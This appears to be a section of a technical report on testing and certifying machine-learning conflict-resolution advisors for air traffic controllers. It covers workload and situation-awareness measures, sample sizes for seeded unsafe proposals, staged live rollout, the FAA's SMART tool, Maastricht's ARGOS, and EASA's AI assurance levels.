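Even if an advisor leaves the traffic equally safe, it might make the controller's work easier or make the controller less able to cope with the next problem. Researchers can look for these effects in several ways.

| Measure | How researchers take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | After a run, the controller rates six aspects of the work | Short peaks in workload |
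| Instantaneous self-assessment (ISA) | The controller rates workload on a five-level scale at intervals during the run | Moments when the controller is too busy to answer |
| Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) | The simulation freezes at unpredictable times and the controller answers questions about the traffic | How quickly the controller could find the answer on the display |
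| Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) | The controller answers one question at a time while the traffic keeps moving | Awareness at busy moments, when the controller can postpone the question |
| Eye tracking | Cameras record where the controller looks | Whether the controller understood what they saw |

NASA-TLX covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and emotional stress. As *NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)* explains, controllers mark each on a 20-unit scale, and the marks are combined into one index. Researchers should also report the six marks separately, because the index might not change if an advisor reduces time pressure but makes the controller work harder to judge unfamiliar manoeuvres.

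ISA ratings can show when the work became hard during a run. Fürstenau and Radüntz (2021), in *Power law model for subjective mental workload*, found that controllers' ISA ratings followed their radio communication load. This supports using ISA to measure ordinary workload, but does not show that it detects the silent effort of checking a proposal.

Asking controllers to rate their workload can also add to it. In *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996), ISA ratings agreed with workload ratings collected afterwards and with heart-rate variability. But participants did worse at their main task, tracking, when they had to give ratings, whether by voice or by hand.

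The FAA trial used a similar keypad with a ten-point scale. It prompted controllers every two minutes and allowed 20 seconds for an answer. They missed 14.8% of the prompts, mostly in the busier second half of each run. An average of the remaining answers may therefore understate the heaviest workload. The missed prompts are themselves useful evidence, so researchers should report how many there were in each condition.

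The best evidence supports SAGAT as the measure of situation awareness. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM detected one in only 64% of studies. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, but none of the 11 that tested SAGAT for these effects found either.

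Some other reviews describe SAGAT as intrusive. A freeze could also give the controller time to think about the traffic, so researchers should measure takeover in separate runs. SAGAT's questions need to fit the job, for example asking which aircraft will need an instruction next. Asking controllers to rate how aware they felt is a poor substitute. Moens and colleagues report that such ratings often disagree with SAGAT and may reflect confidence instead.

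Eye tracking can show whether a controller looked at the aircraft in a proposal before accepting it. A controller who never looked cannot have checked the proposal properly, but looking does not prove a proper check. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes "looking-but-not-seeing" errors, in which people follow wrong advice even though they opened the information that contradicts it. Eye trackers can also interfere with controllers' work, and controllers in the FAA trial rated this interference at 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10.

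### How many unsafe proposals a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that controllers accept less than 1% of unsafe proposals, researchers would need about 300 independent trials with unsafe proposals and no acceptances. This follows from the same 3/*n* limit that applies to simulation runs without a loss. If controllers accept one unsafe proposal, the requirement rises to about 475 trials, and if they accept two, it rises to about 630.

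Controllers are likely to pass such a test only if their true rate of accepting unsafe proposals is well below the limit. If they accept 0.5% of unsafe proposals, they have only a 22% chance of accepting none in 300. Even at 0.1%, they would fail about a quarter of the time. Researchers who expect a few acceptances should plan a larger test that allows for them.

The trials are also not independent if each controller judges several proposals, because some people check more carefully than others. Let ρ be the correlation between the decisions of one controller. It is 0 if all controllers have the same tendency to accept unsafe advice, and 1 if each controller always makes the same decision. With *k* controllers judging *m* unsafe proposals each, the equivalent number of independent trials is approximately

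$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 36 controllers and ρ = 0.1, each controller would have to judge 45 unsafe proposals, for a total of 1,620 judgments, to provide the equivalent of 300 independent judgments. Adding controllers sharply reduces both the number each must judge and the total.

| Controllers | Unsafe proposals each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | No number is enough | – |
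| 36 | 45 | 1,620 |
| 40 | 27 | 1,080 |
| 72 | 7 | 504 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 |

Showing more proposals to the same controllers eventually adds almost no evidence, because the equivalent number of independent proposals can never exceed *k*/ρ. For 30 controllers and ρ = 0.1, that limit is exactly 300. A slightly higher correlation matters a lot, and at ρ = 0.12 even 36 controllers could not provide enough evidence. Researchers would have to estimate ρ in a pilot study, because if nobody accepts an unsafe proposal in the main experiment, its data contain no information about how much controllers differ.

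A 1% limit may be far stricter than an advisor needs. In the earlier example, where 0.5% of the advice was unsafe, the advisor improved safety as long as controllers accepted less than 40% of the unsafe proposals and rejected no sound ones. Fourteen independent trials in which controllers accept no unsafe proposals are enough to show an acceptance rate below 20%. The limit should therefore come from the safety case, which specifies how much risk the controller has to remove.

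### Why researchers have to plant errors

If one proposal in 200 is unsafe, controllers have to judge about 60,000 proposals to meet 300 unsafe ones. At the NASA trial's rate of about 13 proposals an hour, this would take roughly 4,600 hours. A study with 36 controllers needs 1,620 unsafe proposals, which would take nearly 25,000 hours. Researchers therefore have to seed the advice by deliberately adding unsafe proposals. If one proposal in 20 were unsafe, a group of 72 controllers could judge the 504 unsafe proposals it needs in about 775 hours in total, or 11 hours each.

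But frequent errors change how people behave. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which researchers call the prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people searching for targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer can miss 40% or more of them. One team tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer improved detection, though they also increased false alarms.

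A seeded experiment can resemble those bursts. It may train controllers to catch errors, so that they do better in the experiment than they would when errors are rare. It may also make them reject sound advice more often, in which case the disuse rate would not carry over to normal work either. Judging a manoeuvre is different from searching an image, but research on automation suggests a similar effect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

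Researchers can measure this effect by giving each controller a long series of sound proposals, then one unsafe proposal at an unpredictable time. If none of 72 controllers accepted the unsafe proposal, the test would put the acceptance rate below 4.1%. This test is less precise than the seeded test but closer to normal service. If controllers accept these first errors much more often than later, frequent ones, the seeded result is too optimistic.

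Seeded errors should also vary. According to *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, drivers who repeatedly meet a few kinds of failure may become practised at handling those in particular. The best errors to seed are the advisor's own mistakes, found through stress testing, including some that got past the safety check. Errors that researchers invent, such as a turn directly towards another aircraft, may be much easier to spot.

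Taking part in an experiment affects how people behave, even when the advisor's errors are realistic. In *Augmented Visual Feedback*, novices with a perfectly reliable conflict display missed 6.6% of conflicts. The researchers suggest that some distrusted the display, or guessed the purpose of the study and changed how they responded. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people try harder to avoid mistakes in a search when they know someone is watching. Experimenters should therefore give controllers the same warning about errors that they would get in service, without telling them how many to expect. Cameras and observers should be as unobtrusive as possible.

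### Who should take part, and for how long

Students are useful for finding faults in a display and for studying broad effects that need hundreds of participants, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often controllers would accept unsafe advice. In *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects*, engineering students gave about equal weight to missing a conflict and reporting a false one. The researchers expect controllers to be more cautious about missing a conflict. Controllers also have to read labels, talk to pilots and coordinate with colleagues while they look for conflicts.

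The main experiment needs licensed controllers from several centres, with a wide range of experience. These controllers are hard to recruit. The MAHALO researchers had each controller for only three hours, so their main experiment repeated just two conflicts. Volunteers may like new technology more than their colleagues do, so an air traffic service should choose some participants at random from its rosters.

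Training should continue until performance stops improving. Participants in the FAA trial had one day of training and thought they needed at least a week. Their workload ratings fell faster over the test days when they had advisories than when they did not. Hah and colleagues assume that a longer trial would have shown lower workload with advisories, but three test days are too few to support that. The advantage might have continued to grow, or it might have disappeared once controllers knew the traffic.

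Longer use can also reduce checking. After an experiment lasting only a few days, controllers may know how to operate the advisor but still distrust its advice. If each controller instead spent four hours a week in the simulator for six months, they would judge about 1,350 proposals. With one error in 200, about seven of those would be unsafe, which is the number needed for each of 72 controllers. The group would need about 7,500 simulator hours, almost ten times as many as if one proposal in 20 contained a seeded error, but errors would be as rare as they are in service. Comparing this group with a second one that worked without the advisor would show whether skills had declined.

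Many sectors have a radar controller and a planner, so researchers should test them together. One may catch an error that the other accepted, or each may assume that the other has checked. The evidence from image searches is discouraging, because having two people search together was one of the six remedies that failed. Testing pairs also makes the experiment larger. If 72 controllers work in fixed pairs, there are only 36 independent units, and each pair has to judge 45 unsafe proposals.

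### Storms and emergencies

Controllers should face storms that close routes, aircraft that lose radio contact and emergency descents as well as routine traffic. In such situations, a learned policy is most likely to meet something absent from its training. The FAA trial included no weather. Researchers should analyse runs with these events separately, because many good results in calm weather could hide a failure in a storm.

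*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) presents an open simulator that could help develop such tests. The simulator combines radio speech, camera images and aircraft positions in six families of scenarios, three at airports and three en route. The en-route scenarios cover ordinary conflicts, emergencies such as bird strikes, and aircraft that do not broadcast their positions. A stored random seed makes each variation repeatable, so researchers can test different advisors on the same event.

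So far, Garib and colleagues have published results only for runways. Their automated assistant gave its first warning an average of 7.7 seconds after a conflict began. They have not yet run a controlled study with pilots or controllers, and the aircraft's motion is simplified. AIRHILT is therefore suitable for rehearsing an experiment and finding its flaws before researchers use controllers' time in a more realistic simulator.

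### Fixing the criteria in advance

Researchers should publish the measures, the limits and the number of participants before they see any results. Otherwise they can stop collecting data when the results look good, or emphasize whichever measure improved. If they test for a difference at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

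Hah and colleagues suggest using Bayesian statistics so that researchers can add participants later, when money becomes available. These methods can update an estimate after each new result, but researchers still need a rule for when to stop, because a team that continues only after disappointing results will produce too many favourable ones.

The criteria also have to cover how controllers respond to sound advice, because controllers who reject it lose the advisor's benefit. For each measure on which the advisor must be no worse than today's tools, the researchers have to state the largest acceptable difference and show that the true difference is probably smaller, because the lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove equal safety.

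### A worked protocol

The following protocol is an illustration. Its numbers come from the examples above and are not a proposed standard.

1. **Preparation.** The researchers publish the criteria and prepare three matched sets of traffic. They select unsafe proposals from the advisor's own failures, and instructors confirm that each would be unsafe if the controller gave no further instructions.
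2. **Training.** Seventy-two licensed controllers, two for each combination of order and traffic, train for at least a week. They continue until their workload ratings and instructors' grades level off.
3. **Comparison.** Each controller works for four hours with today's tools, four with the conventional advisor and four with the learned one. The researchers add no errors. They record losses, closest distances and NASA-TLX ratings, instructors grade the runs without knowing the condition, and separate runs use SAGAT.
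4. **The first error.** Each controller uses the learned advisor for about 15 hours over several weeks and judges 200 proposals. One of the last 50 is unsafe. If no more than 8 of the 72 controllers accept it, the acceptance rate is below 20% at 95% confidence.
5. **Frequent errors.** Each controller judges 140 more proposals, of which seven are unsafe. If the correlation is 0.1 and nobody accepts any of the 504, the rate under these conditions is below 1%. The traffic also contains conflicts that the advisor misses, so that the researchers can compare detection times with those for the same conflicts under today's tools.
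6. **Teams and failures.** The controllers form 36 pairs and handle storms, emergencies and a shift change. The advisor fails once with a message and once without, at times that vary between pairs.

The learned advisor would pass only if it met both acceptance limits and controllers rejected no more than 20% of its sound proposals. Losses of separation, instructors' safety grades and the detection of missed conflicts would also have to be no worse than with today's tools, within the margins fixed in advance. If controllers passed the test with frequent errors but more than eight accepted the first error, the advisor would fail, because errors in service would be closer to the rare case.

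## From silent running to live traffic

Controllers in an experiment know that the aircraft are not real, and simulated traffic lacks some of the oddities of real traffic. An air traffic service can close these gaps gradually by first running the advisor on live data with no way for its advice to reach a pilot, then letting controllers use it where mistakes are easiest to correct.

European air traffic services already test new tools in steps before deployment. NATS's *AAWG members stood together* (2026) describes prototypes that go from quick, rough trials to realistic simulation, with controllers involved along the way. The four stages below would follow the last simulation. They are illustrative, and each would also need any approval the regulator requires.

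| Stage | Who sees the advice | What it can reveal | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody during the shift | Unsafe proposals, missed conflicts and faults in the live data | More unsafe proposals than the simulations predicted |
| Second-controller trial | A controller who is not responsible for the traffic | Whether the advice makes sense and comes in time | The second controller accepts too many planted errors |
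| Quiet sectors | The responsible controller, in light traffic | How controllers use advice when they answer for the result | A pilot receives an unsafe clearance that the advisor proposed |
| Wider use | Responsible controllers, in busier traffic | Effects of heavy traffic and long use | Another such clearance, or worse performance when the advisor is off |

### Silent running

In silent running, the advisor receives the live radar tracks, flight plans and weather, and a computer records its proposals while controllers work as usual. This produces far more data than an experiment. If the advisor makes 10 proposals an hour in each of 20 sectors, for 12 hours a day, it makes 72,000 proposals in 30 days. If 0.5% are unsafe, that is 360, compared with about ten in an experiment that uses 150 hours of controllers' time. The advisor also has to cope with late radar updates and wrongly entered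 flight plans, which a simulator may leave out.

The weakness of silent running is that no aircraft flies the manoeuvres the advisor proposes. Suppose the advisor proposes a right turn, but the controller has the aircraft climb instead. To find out what the turn would have done, researchers have to simulate it from the moment of the proposal and decide how the other aircraft would have moved. Replaying the controller's later instructions would put those aircraft on paths chosen in response to the climb. Researchers can instead simulate the traffic with no further instructions, which tests whether the turn ensures separation but can't show how the traffic would have developed over the next half hour.

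Simulation errors matter more when unsafe advice is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 proposals are unsafe, and the simulation correctly marks 90% of these as unsafe but also wrongly marks 1% of the safe ones. It would mark about 145 proposals, of which only 45 were unsafe. The apparent rate of unsafe advice would be 1.45% instead of the true 0.5%, so instructors would have to review the marked cases. A wind error that affects both the advisor and the simulation would instead let unsafe proposals pass as safe.

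Missed conflicts are also hard to count because controllers resolve almost all conflicts before aircraft come too close. Researchers can search the recordings for pairs of aircraft that a controller moved apart and the advisor never flagged. Some of these pairs would have passed safely anyway, so researchers have to simulate them too.

When the controller happens to give the clearance that the advisor proposed, the radar shows the real outcome. These cases are valuable for checking the simulator, but they are a poor sample of the advice because they include only manoeuvres that a controller also chose.

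The service should set the stopping limits before the trial begins. If earlier tests put the unsafe share at 0.5%, about 10 of 2,000 proposals should be unsafe. With a rule that stops the trial at 18 unsafe proposals, there is a 1.4% chance of wrongly halting an advisor whose true unsafe share is 0.5%, and about a 70% chance of halting one whose true share is 1%.

### A second controller, then quiet sectors

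In the next stage, a second controller sits at a separate display, sees the same traffic and judges each proposal without passing it on. This shows whether the advice arrives early enough in real traffic and why controllers would turn it down. Researchers can deliberately include unsafe proposals at this stage but not later, because no service could knowingly show one to the controller in charge of real aircraft.

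The second controller makes no radio calls and is not responsible for the outcome, so their judgement may be more careful or more casual than a busy colleague's. The trial also needs a rule that the second controller must speak up at once if the advisor flags a conflict that the responsible controller seems to have missed. Researchers should then record that the trial changed the traffic.

The responsible controller can then start to use the advice in a quiet sector or at night. Light traffic gives the controller more time to check a proposal and more free airspace to resolve the situation if the proposal is bad. Air traffic services already try out other equipment this way. LVNL's *Major step towards new air traffic control system* describes how the Dutch service handled Schiphol's traffic from a new radar room for one December night. Several more years of development and testing were planned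 before adoption.

Results from quiet sectors may not carry over to busy ones. In the earlier example, unsafe advice was nine times as common in heavy traffic as in light traffic. Controllers may also check the advice less carefully when little is happening. EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) proposes taking controllers out of simple traffic altogether, on the grounds that low workload is unsuitable for people.

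The service should therefore expand use of the advisor by raising the traffic level in steps. At each step, it should turn the advisor off for some randomly chosen shifts. If controllers chose when to use it, they might save it for easy traffic, or for traffic they were struggling with, and either habit would distort the comparison between work with and without the advisor. Shifts without it would also keep controllers in practice and show whether their skills were declining. But losses of separation are too rare to guide decisions about each step, so the service would have to rely on how close aircraft came to each other and on instructors' reviews.

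### What the record of accepted advice leaves out

Once controllers use the advice, radar shows what happened after each accepted proposal, but not what would have happened after the rejected ones. Controllers reject some of those because they are unsafe. Suppose 200 of an advisor's 10,000 proposals are unsafe, and controllers accept 60% of the sound proposals and 5% of the unsafe ones. Only 10 of the 5,890 accepted proposals would be unsafe, or about 0.17%, compared with 2% of all proposals.

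| | Sound | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Accepted | 5,880 | 10 | 0.17% |
| Rejected | 3,920 | 190 | 4.6% |

The advisor was wrong in one of every 50 proposals, but the accepted proposals look about twelve times safer, with ten unsafe clearances in 5,890. Counting only losses of separation makes the advisor look safer still. If controllers notice eight of the ten unsafe clearances in time and correct them with another instruction, the record shows two losses in 5,890 accepted proposals, or about one in 2,900.

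With *e* for the unsafe share of all advice, *m* for the probability of accepting unsafe advice and *r* for the share of sound advice that controllers reject, the unsafe share of accepted advice is

$$\frac{e\,m}{e\,m + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

Many combinations of *e*, *m* and *r* give the same answer. If a much better advisor made only 17 unsafe proposals in 10,000, and its controllers accepted 59% of sound and unsafe proposals alike, they would also accept 5,880 sound proposals and 10 unsafe ones. The record of accepted advice therefore doesn't show whether a poor advisor has careful controllers or a good advisor has careless ones.

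Instructors could distinguish these two cases by reviewing a random sample of only 300 rejected proposals. They would expect to find about 14 unsafe proposals from the poor advisor and an average of 0.5 from the good one. Controllers' stated reasons for rejecting proposals can't replace this review, because a controller may reject an unsafe manoeuvre simply because it is too much work. If the advisor runs only on request, as NASA's did, the service should also run it silently on conflicts for which controllers didn't request advice.

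### SMART: a live recommender for traffic flow

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI recommender called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington. SMART predicts where there will be more flights than the airspace can take, but it does not separate aircraft. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams to make these predictions, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing. FAA staff can then consider changing schedules and routes hours or days ahead. According to Quartz (2026), the software would flag some scheduling problems 45 days ahead and suggest moving flights by a few minutes.

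The FAA's wording can make the two tasks easy to confuse. *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management* (Graham, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that SMART can "identify potential conflicts". These seem to be clashes between flight plans or schedules rather than predicted losses of separation. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, described the problem that way to the Senate in May, when he spoke of solving it before any flight leaves the ground (Bedford, 2026).

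People review each recommendation several times. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026) reports that specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command center in Virginia. The command center passes them to the affected facilities, where local managers decide what to do. Airlines can then accept or decline a new route, according to *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026).

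Hurt reports that the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October. On 10 November the agency announced its expansion to all 22 en-route centres. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) gives the FAA's results up to then as 180 rerouted flights, which saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. Delta Air Lines told Hurt that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%.

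Like any record of accepted advice, these figures don't show what would have happened if the facilities had accepted the eight recommendations they declined, or how many others staff had dropped earlier. The savings are estimated by comparing each flight with a route it did not fly. Neither the savings nor the acceptance rate measures safety.

More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standard that SMART had to meet before national use. The FAA announced the national expansion 50 days after the launch, but if the evaluation began at launch, it would run until 20 December. Ryan notes that the FAA did not address the questions about testing and training in its announcement. A staged rollout protects the public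 only if the results of one stage can delay the next, and it is hard to see how the evaluation's results could have delayed this expansion.

The stakes are lower than for a separation advisor, which may partly excuse the pace. A bad reroute usually wastes time and fuel, and controllers still separate the aircraft on the new route. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant as saying in May that the project did not focus on "safety critical functions". That is true of the project's purpose but less clearly true of its effects, because reroutes also change which sectors are busy, and a run of bad recommendations could overload a controller.

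SMART is part of a 12-year contract worth about $875 million that the FAA awarded to Air Space Intelligence in June. FedScoop reports that the contract also pays for a central platform for traffic-flow data, so SMART accounts for only part of that sum.

Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told Hurt that better weather information lets flights use airspace that the older system would have ruled out. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, sees "massive potential". Some labour unions warn that the modernisation must not reduce human jobs, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has firmly rejected replacing controllers with AI. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) describes many aviation experts as wary. In *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), critics say that SMART would not solve the larger problems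 of air traffic control. That criticism could be right even if a tool for routes and schedules works well.

### ARGOS: automating simple traffic first

The ARGOS prototype at Maastricht is much closer to a separation advisor. The Maastricht centre controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would show the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones to the controller and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself.

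ARGOS began as an idea for automating control between 1 and 3 in the morning. Its rules of thumb are to send each aircraft straight to its exit point, let it climb as soon as possible and start its descent as late as possible, provided no conflict results. The distance it must keep between aircraft grows with how far ahead it predicts. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* gives 5 nautical miles for the present, 6 for one minute ahead and 8 for eight minutes ahead. The 2019 version required only 6.5 miles at eight minutes. For two airliners eight minutes from meeting head-on at 480 knots each, an 8-mile gap requires a turn of about 7 degrees, instead of the 4.5 needed for the separation minimum.

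Machine learning has a supporting role, such as estimating an aircraft's speed and climb rate from its type, its airline and the temperature. ARGOS would send clearances by datalink and then compare them with what the aircraft reports, including the level the pilot has selected. This would catch some of the errors a controller now catches by listening to the readback.

The Maastricht planners intend to automate simple traffic fully in a restricted setting and then expand that setting, while controllers keep the complex traffic and receive decision support for it. They deliberately avoided the usual sequence of advice first and autonomy later because they expected that handing over one function after another, for all traffic, would leave controllers merely monitoring a highly automated system. A 2019 slide of the planned arrangement bears the date 12 December 2028. Carvell and colleagues report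 that ARGOS was still not in operation as of January 2026.

Controllers at Maastricht have tried parts of this idea in the simulations described in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025). They mostly ignored suggestions about which flights to hand over, and most rejected giving the automation a whole sector. They preferred to divide flights by how much the flights interacted, and they agreed fairly well on which were very simple or very complex. The difficult cases were conflicts between an aircraft under the controller and one under the automation. De Rooij concludes that to reduce these conflicts, the automation has to be able to give the same instructions as a controller and have the same information about agreements with neighbouring sectors.

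The plan has the advantage that controllers do not have to approve thousands of routine proposals, but it requires proof from the start that the automation is safe without a person checking each decision. EUROCONTROL accepts that controllers would not know about every decision in simple traffic, and it assumes that ARGOS will bring them back in when necessary, which is demanding. Students with an automatic resolver took 12 seconds longer to deal with conflicts it had missed, and in those cases it gave no warning that it needed help.

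### How far a good record supports autonomy

A good record as a recommender is evidence for continuing to use the advisor with similar controllers and traffic, but much weaker evidence for letting it act alone. If the advisor that made 200 unsafe proposals issued them all as clearances itself, pilots would receive 200 unsafe ones instead of the 10 that controllers let through.

Reviewing rejected advice fills part of this gap by estimating *e* for all proposals. It does not show what would happen if no controller corrected an accepted clearance that was going wrong or noticed a conflict the advisor had missed. An autonomous system would also have to handle traffic shaped by its own earlier decisions, whereas a recommender works in traffic that a controller keeps adjusting.

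Silent running is in one respect better evidence for autonomy than advisory use, because it covers every proposal, including those a controller would reject. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one proposal in 100,000 is unsafe, the service would need about 300,000 proposals with no unsafe ones. At 2,400 a day, that takes 125 days. The result would still depend on simulated outcomes, so running for longer would not expose an error that the advisor and the simulation share.

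Experience with the system as an advisor can still help a service choose where autonomy might begin. The service could look for conditions, such as a few aircraft on well-separated routes at night, in which instructors find no unsafe proposals, accepted or rejected. It could then test the system acting alone under those conditions. The tests would start again in simulation, with the system controlling a whole sector for hours and handling the traffic situations its own decisions create, and then repeat the staged introduction.

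## What aviation regulators require

An air traffic service generally needs its regulator's agreement before controllers use a learned advisor on live traffic. In Europe, the technical rules come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (EASA, 2024), published as Issue 2 in March 2024, is the closest thing to a list of the evidence it expects. The paper is not binding, but EASA wrote in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was applying the first two such papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules do not cover.

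### Who decides and who acts

In Issue 2, EASA classifies AI systems by who makes decisions and who carries them out. At Level 1 (assistance to humans), the user makes every decision and takes every action. Level 1A systems improve what the user perceives, and Level 1B systems help the user choose what to do. At Level 2 (human-AI teaming), the system can select and carry out actions, while the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. Level 2A systems help users reach their own goals (cooperation), and Level 2B systems work with users towards a shared goal (collaboration).

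At Level 3 (advanced automation), the system has full authority. A person safeguards it remotely at Level 3A, and nobody supervises it at Level 3B. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, also lists a Level 0 for systems that process information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

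These definitions suggest the following levels for separation advice.

| Form of advice | Who decides | Who carries it out | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict prediction, or a check of the controller's own plan | Controller | Controller | 1A |
| One proposal, or several ranked options | Controller | Controller | 1B |
| A proposal that the system transmits after one click | Controller | System | 2A |
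| Execution after a period of notice | System, unless the controller objects | System | 2A or 2B |
| Automatic control that alerts a controller when it needs help | System | System | 3A |
| Automatic control with no controller | System | System | 3B |

The recommender that Brittain and colleagues proposed is at EASA's Level 1B. Letting the controller send a recommendation with one click would leave the decision with the controller but probably move the system to Level 2, because at Level 1 the user carries out every action. A developer could argue that the click is the controller's action, much like sending a typed message. The developer should settle this with EASA early, because the level affects which objectives apply.

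A system that carries out a manoeuvre after notifying the controller stays at Level 2 only if the controller can really override it. AWARE's execution mode gives the controller 30 seconds to do so. A controller who spends those seconds talking to another aircraft is not overseeing the manoeuvre, and the system in effect has the full authority that defines Level 3. Shortening the notice can therefore raise the level even if the cancel button stays on the display.

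SESAR JU's roadmap and EASA number their levels differently. The roadmap's "director" works at automation level 2, but a director who still issues each clearance is using what EASA calls a Level 1B system. SESAR's level 4, where a "safeguarder" watches a fully autonomous system, is closer to EASA's Level 3A.

### What the evidence has to cover

Developers can trace each function of conventional software to a written requirement, but they can't do this for each behaviour of a trained network. EASA therefore asks them to define the conditions that the whole system must handle (the operational domain) and those that its AI component must handle (the operational design domain). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of EASA's later draft, the agency treats the two domains as a "proxy" for traceability.

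An advisor's operational domain might be two named sectors with working radar, no more than 15 aircraft and no storms closing routes. The design domain would give the permitted range of each network input, such as speed, climb rate and number of neighbours. These ranges are necessary but not sufficient, because 15 aircraft can each be within the limits and still form a pattern that never occurred in training.

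Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained system must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to data it has not seen, and stay robust in all foreseeable conditions. EASA arranges the work in a W shape by adding a second V to the usual V of requirements and tests. One V covers the data and training, and the other covers building the trained model into the finished system.

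This is easiest to apply to a model that learns from controllers' recorded solutions, since reviewers can inspect the recordings for errors and gaps. The 2023 policy learned from simulated traffic, so its developers would have to justify the simulator and the reward, including the penalties they set by trial and error, instead of a data set.

EASA's objectives include a bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than in its tests. Hoeffding's inequality provides a simple one. If a policy fails in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent test scenarios, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is at most

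$$\hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 scenarios, the second term is 1.2 percentage points, which is too coarse for an advisor expected to give unsafe advice 0.5% of the time. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million scenarios. Other bounds are tighter when failures are rare, such as the 3/*n* limit for tests with no failures. All these bounds assume that future traffic resembles the test traffic, so a new route structure would require new tests.

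EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers and accident investigators need a detailed account of how the model works, whereas controllers need explanations they can use during a shift. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary written for drone operators, gives the example of an assistant that suggests conflict resolutions. The assistant would have to explain its reasoning clearly and let the controller override it instantly.

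EASA's definition does not mention acceptance, so an explanation could satisfy it without making controllers accept more advice. But a correct explanation that takes 40 seconds to read would not meet the definition's timing requirement if the proposal is valid for only 30 seconds.

The human factors part of Issue 2 also covers teaming, interaction style, and how errors and failures are managed. For an advisor, this means showing that controllers can catch its mistakes and their own, and can continue safely when the advisor stops working. EASA's 2026 paper states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

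Once the system is in service, recorded data have to support continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that under its proposed rules, organisations would define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The system could not keep learning during operations, and every new version of the model would require a documented change.

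Under that restriction, if an air traffic service personalised its advice by updating a separate model for each of 200 controllers every month, it would have to document 2,400 changes a year. A single model with a few settings, such as the miss distance each controller prefers, would be much easier to manage.

Simulation, records and analysis can supply much of this evidence, but some of it has to come from controllers working with the advisor.

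| Area | Evidence that does not need controllers | What a human-in-the-loop experiment has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Limits on traffic and inputs; automatic detection of traffic outside them | Whether controllers notice, and cope, when the advisor leaves its domain |
| Learning assurance | Tests on unseen traffic and searches for failures | Little, though instructors should help define unsafe advice |
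| Explainability | Whether the explanation matches how the system chose | Whether controllers understand it in time to use it |
| Human factors | Estimates of reading and radio time | How often controllers accept unsafe advice, and how well they recover from failures |
| Monitoring | Recording and indicators, tested in silent running | Whether controllers report doubtful advice and respond to warnings |

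The experiments that Brittain and colleagues asked for would therefore supply the evidence for the human factors objectives and part of the evidence for explainability. A developer who left these experiments until the end might have to change the display, the timing of advice or the operating limits, and then repeat some of the technical tests.

### European rules since 2024

EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general standards for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September.

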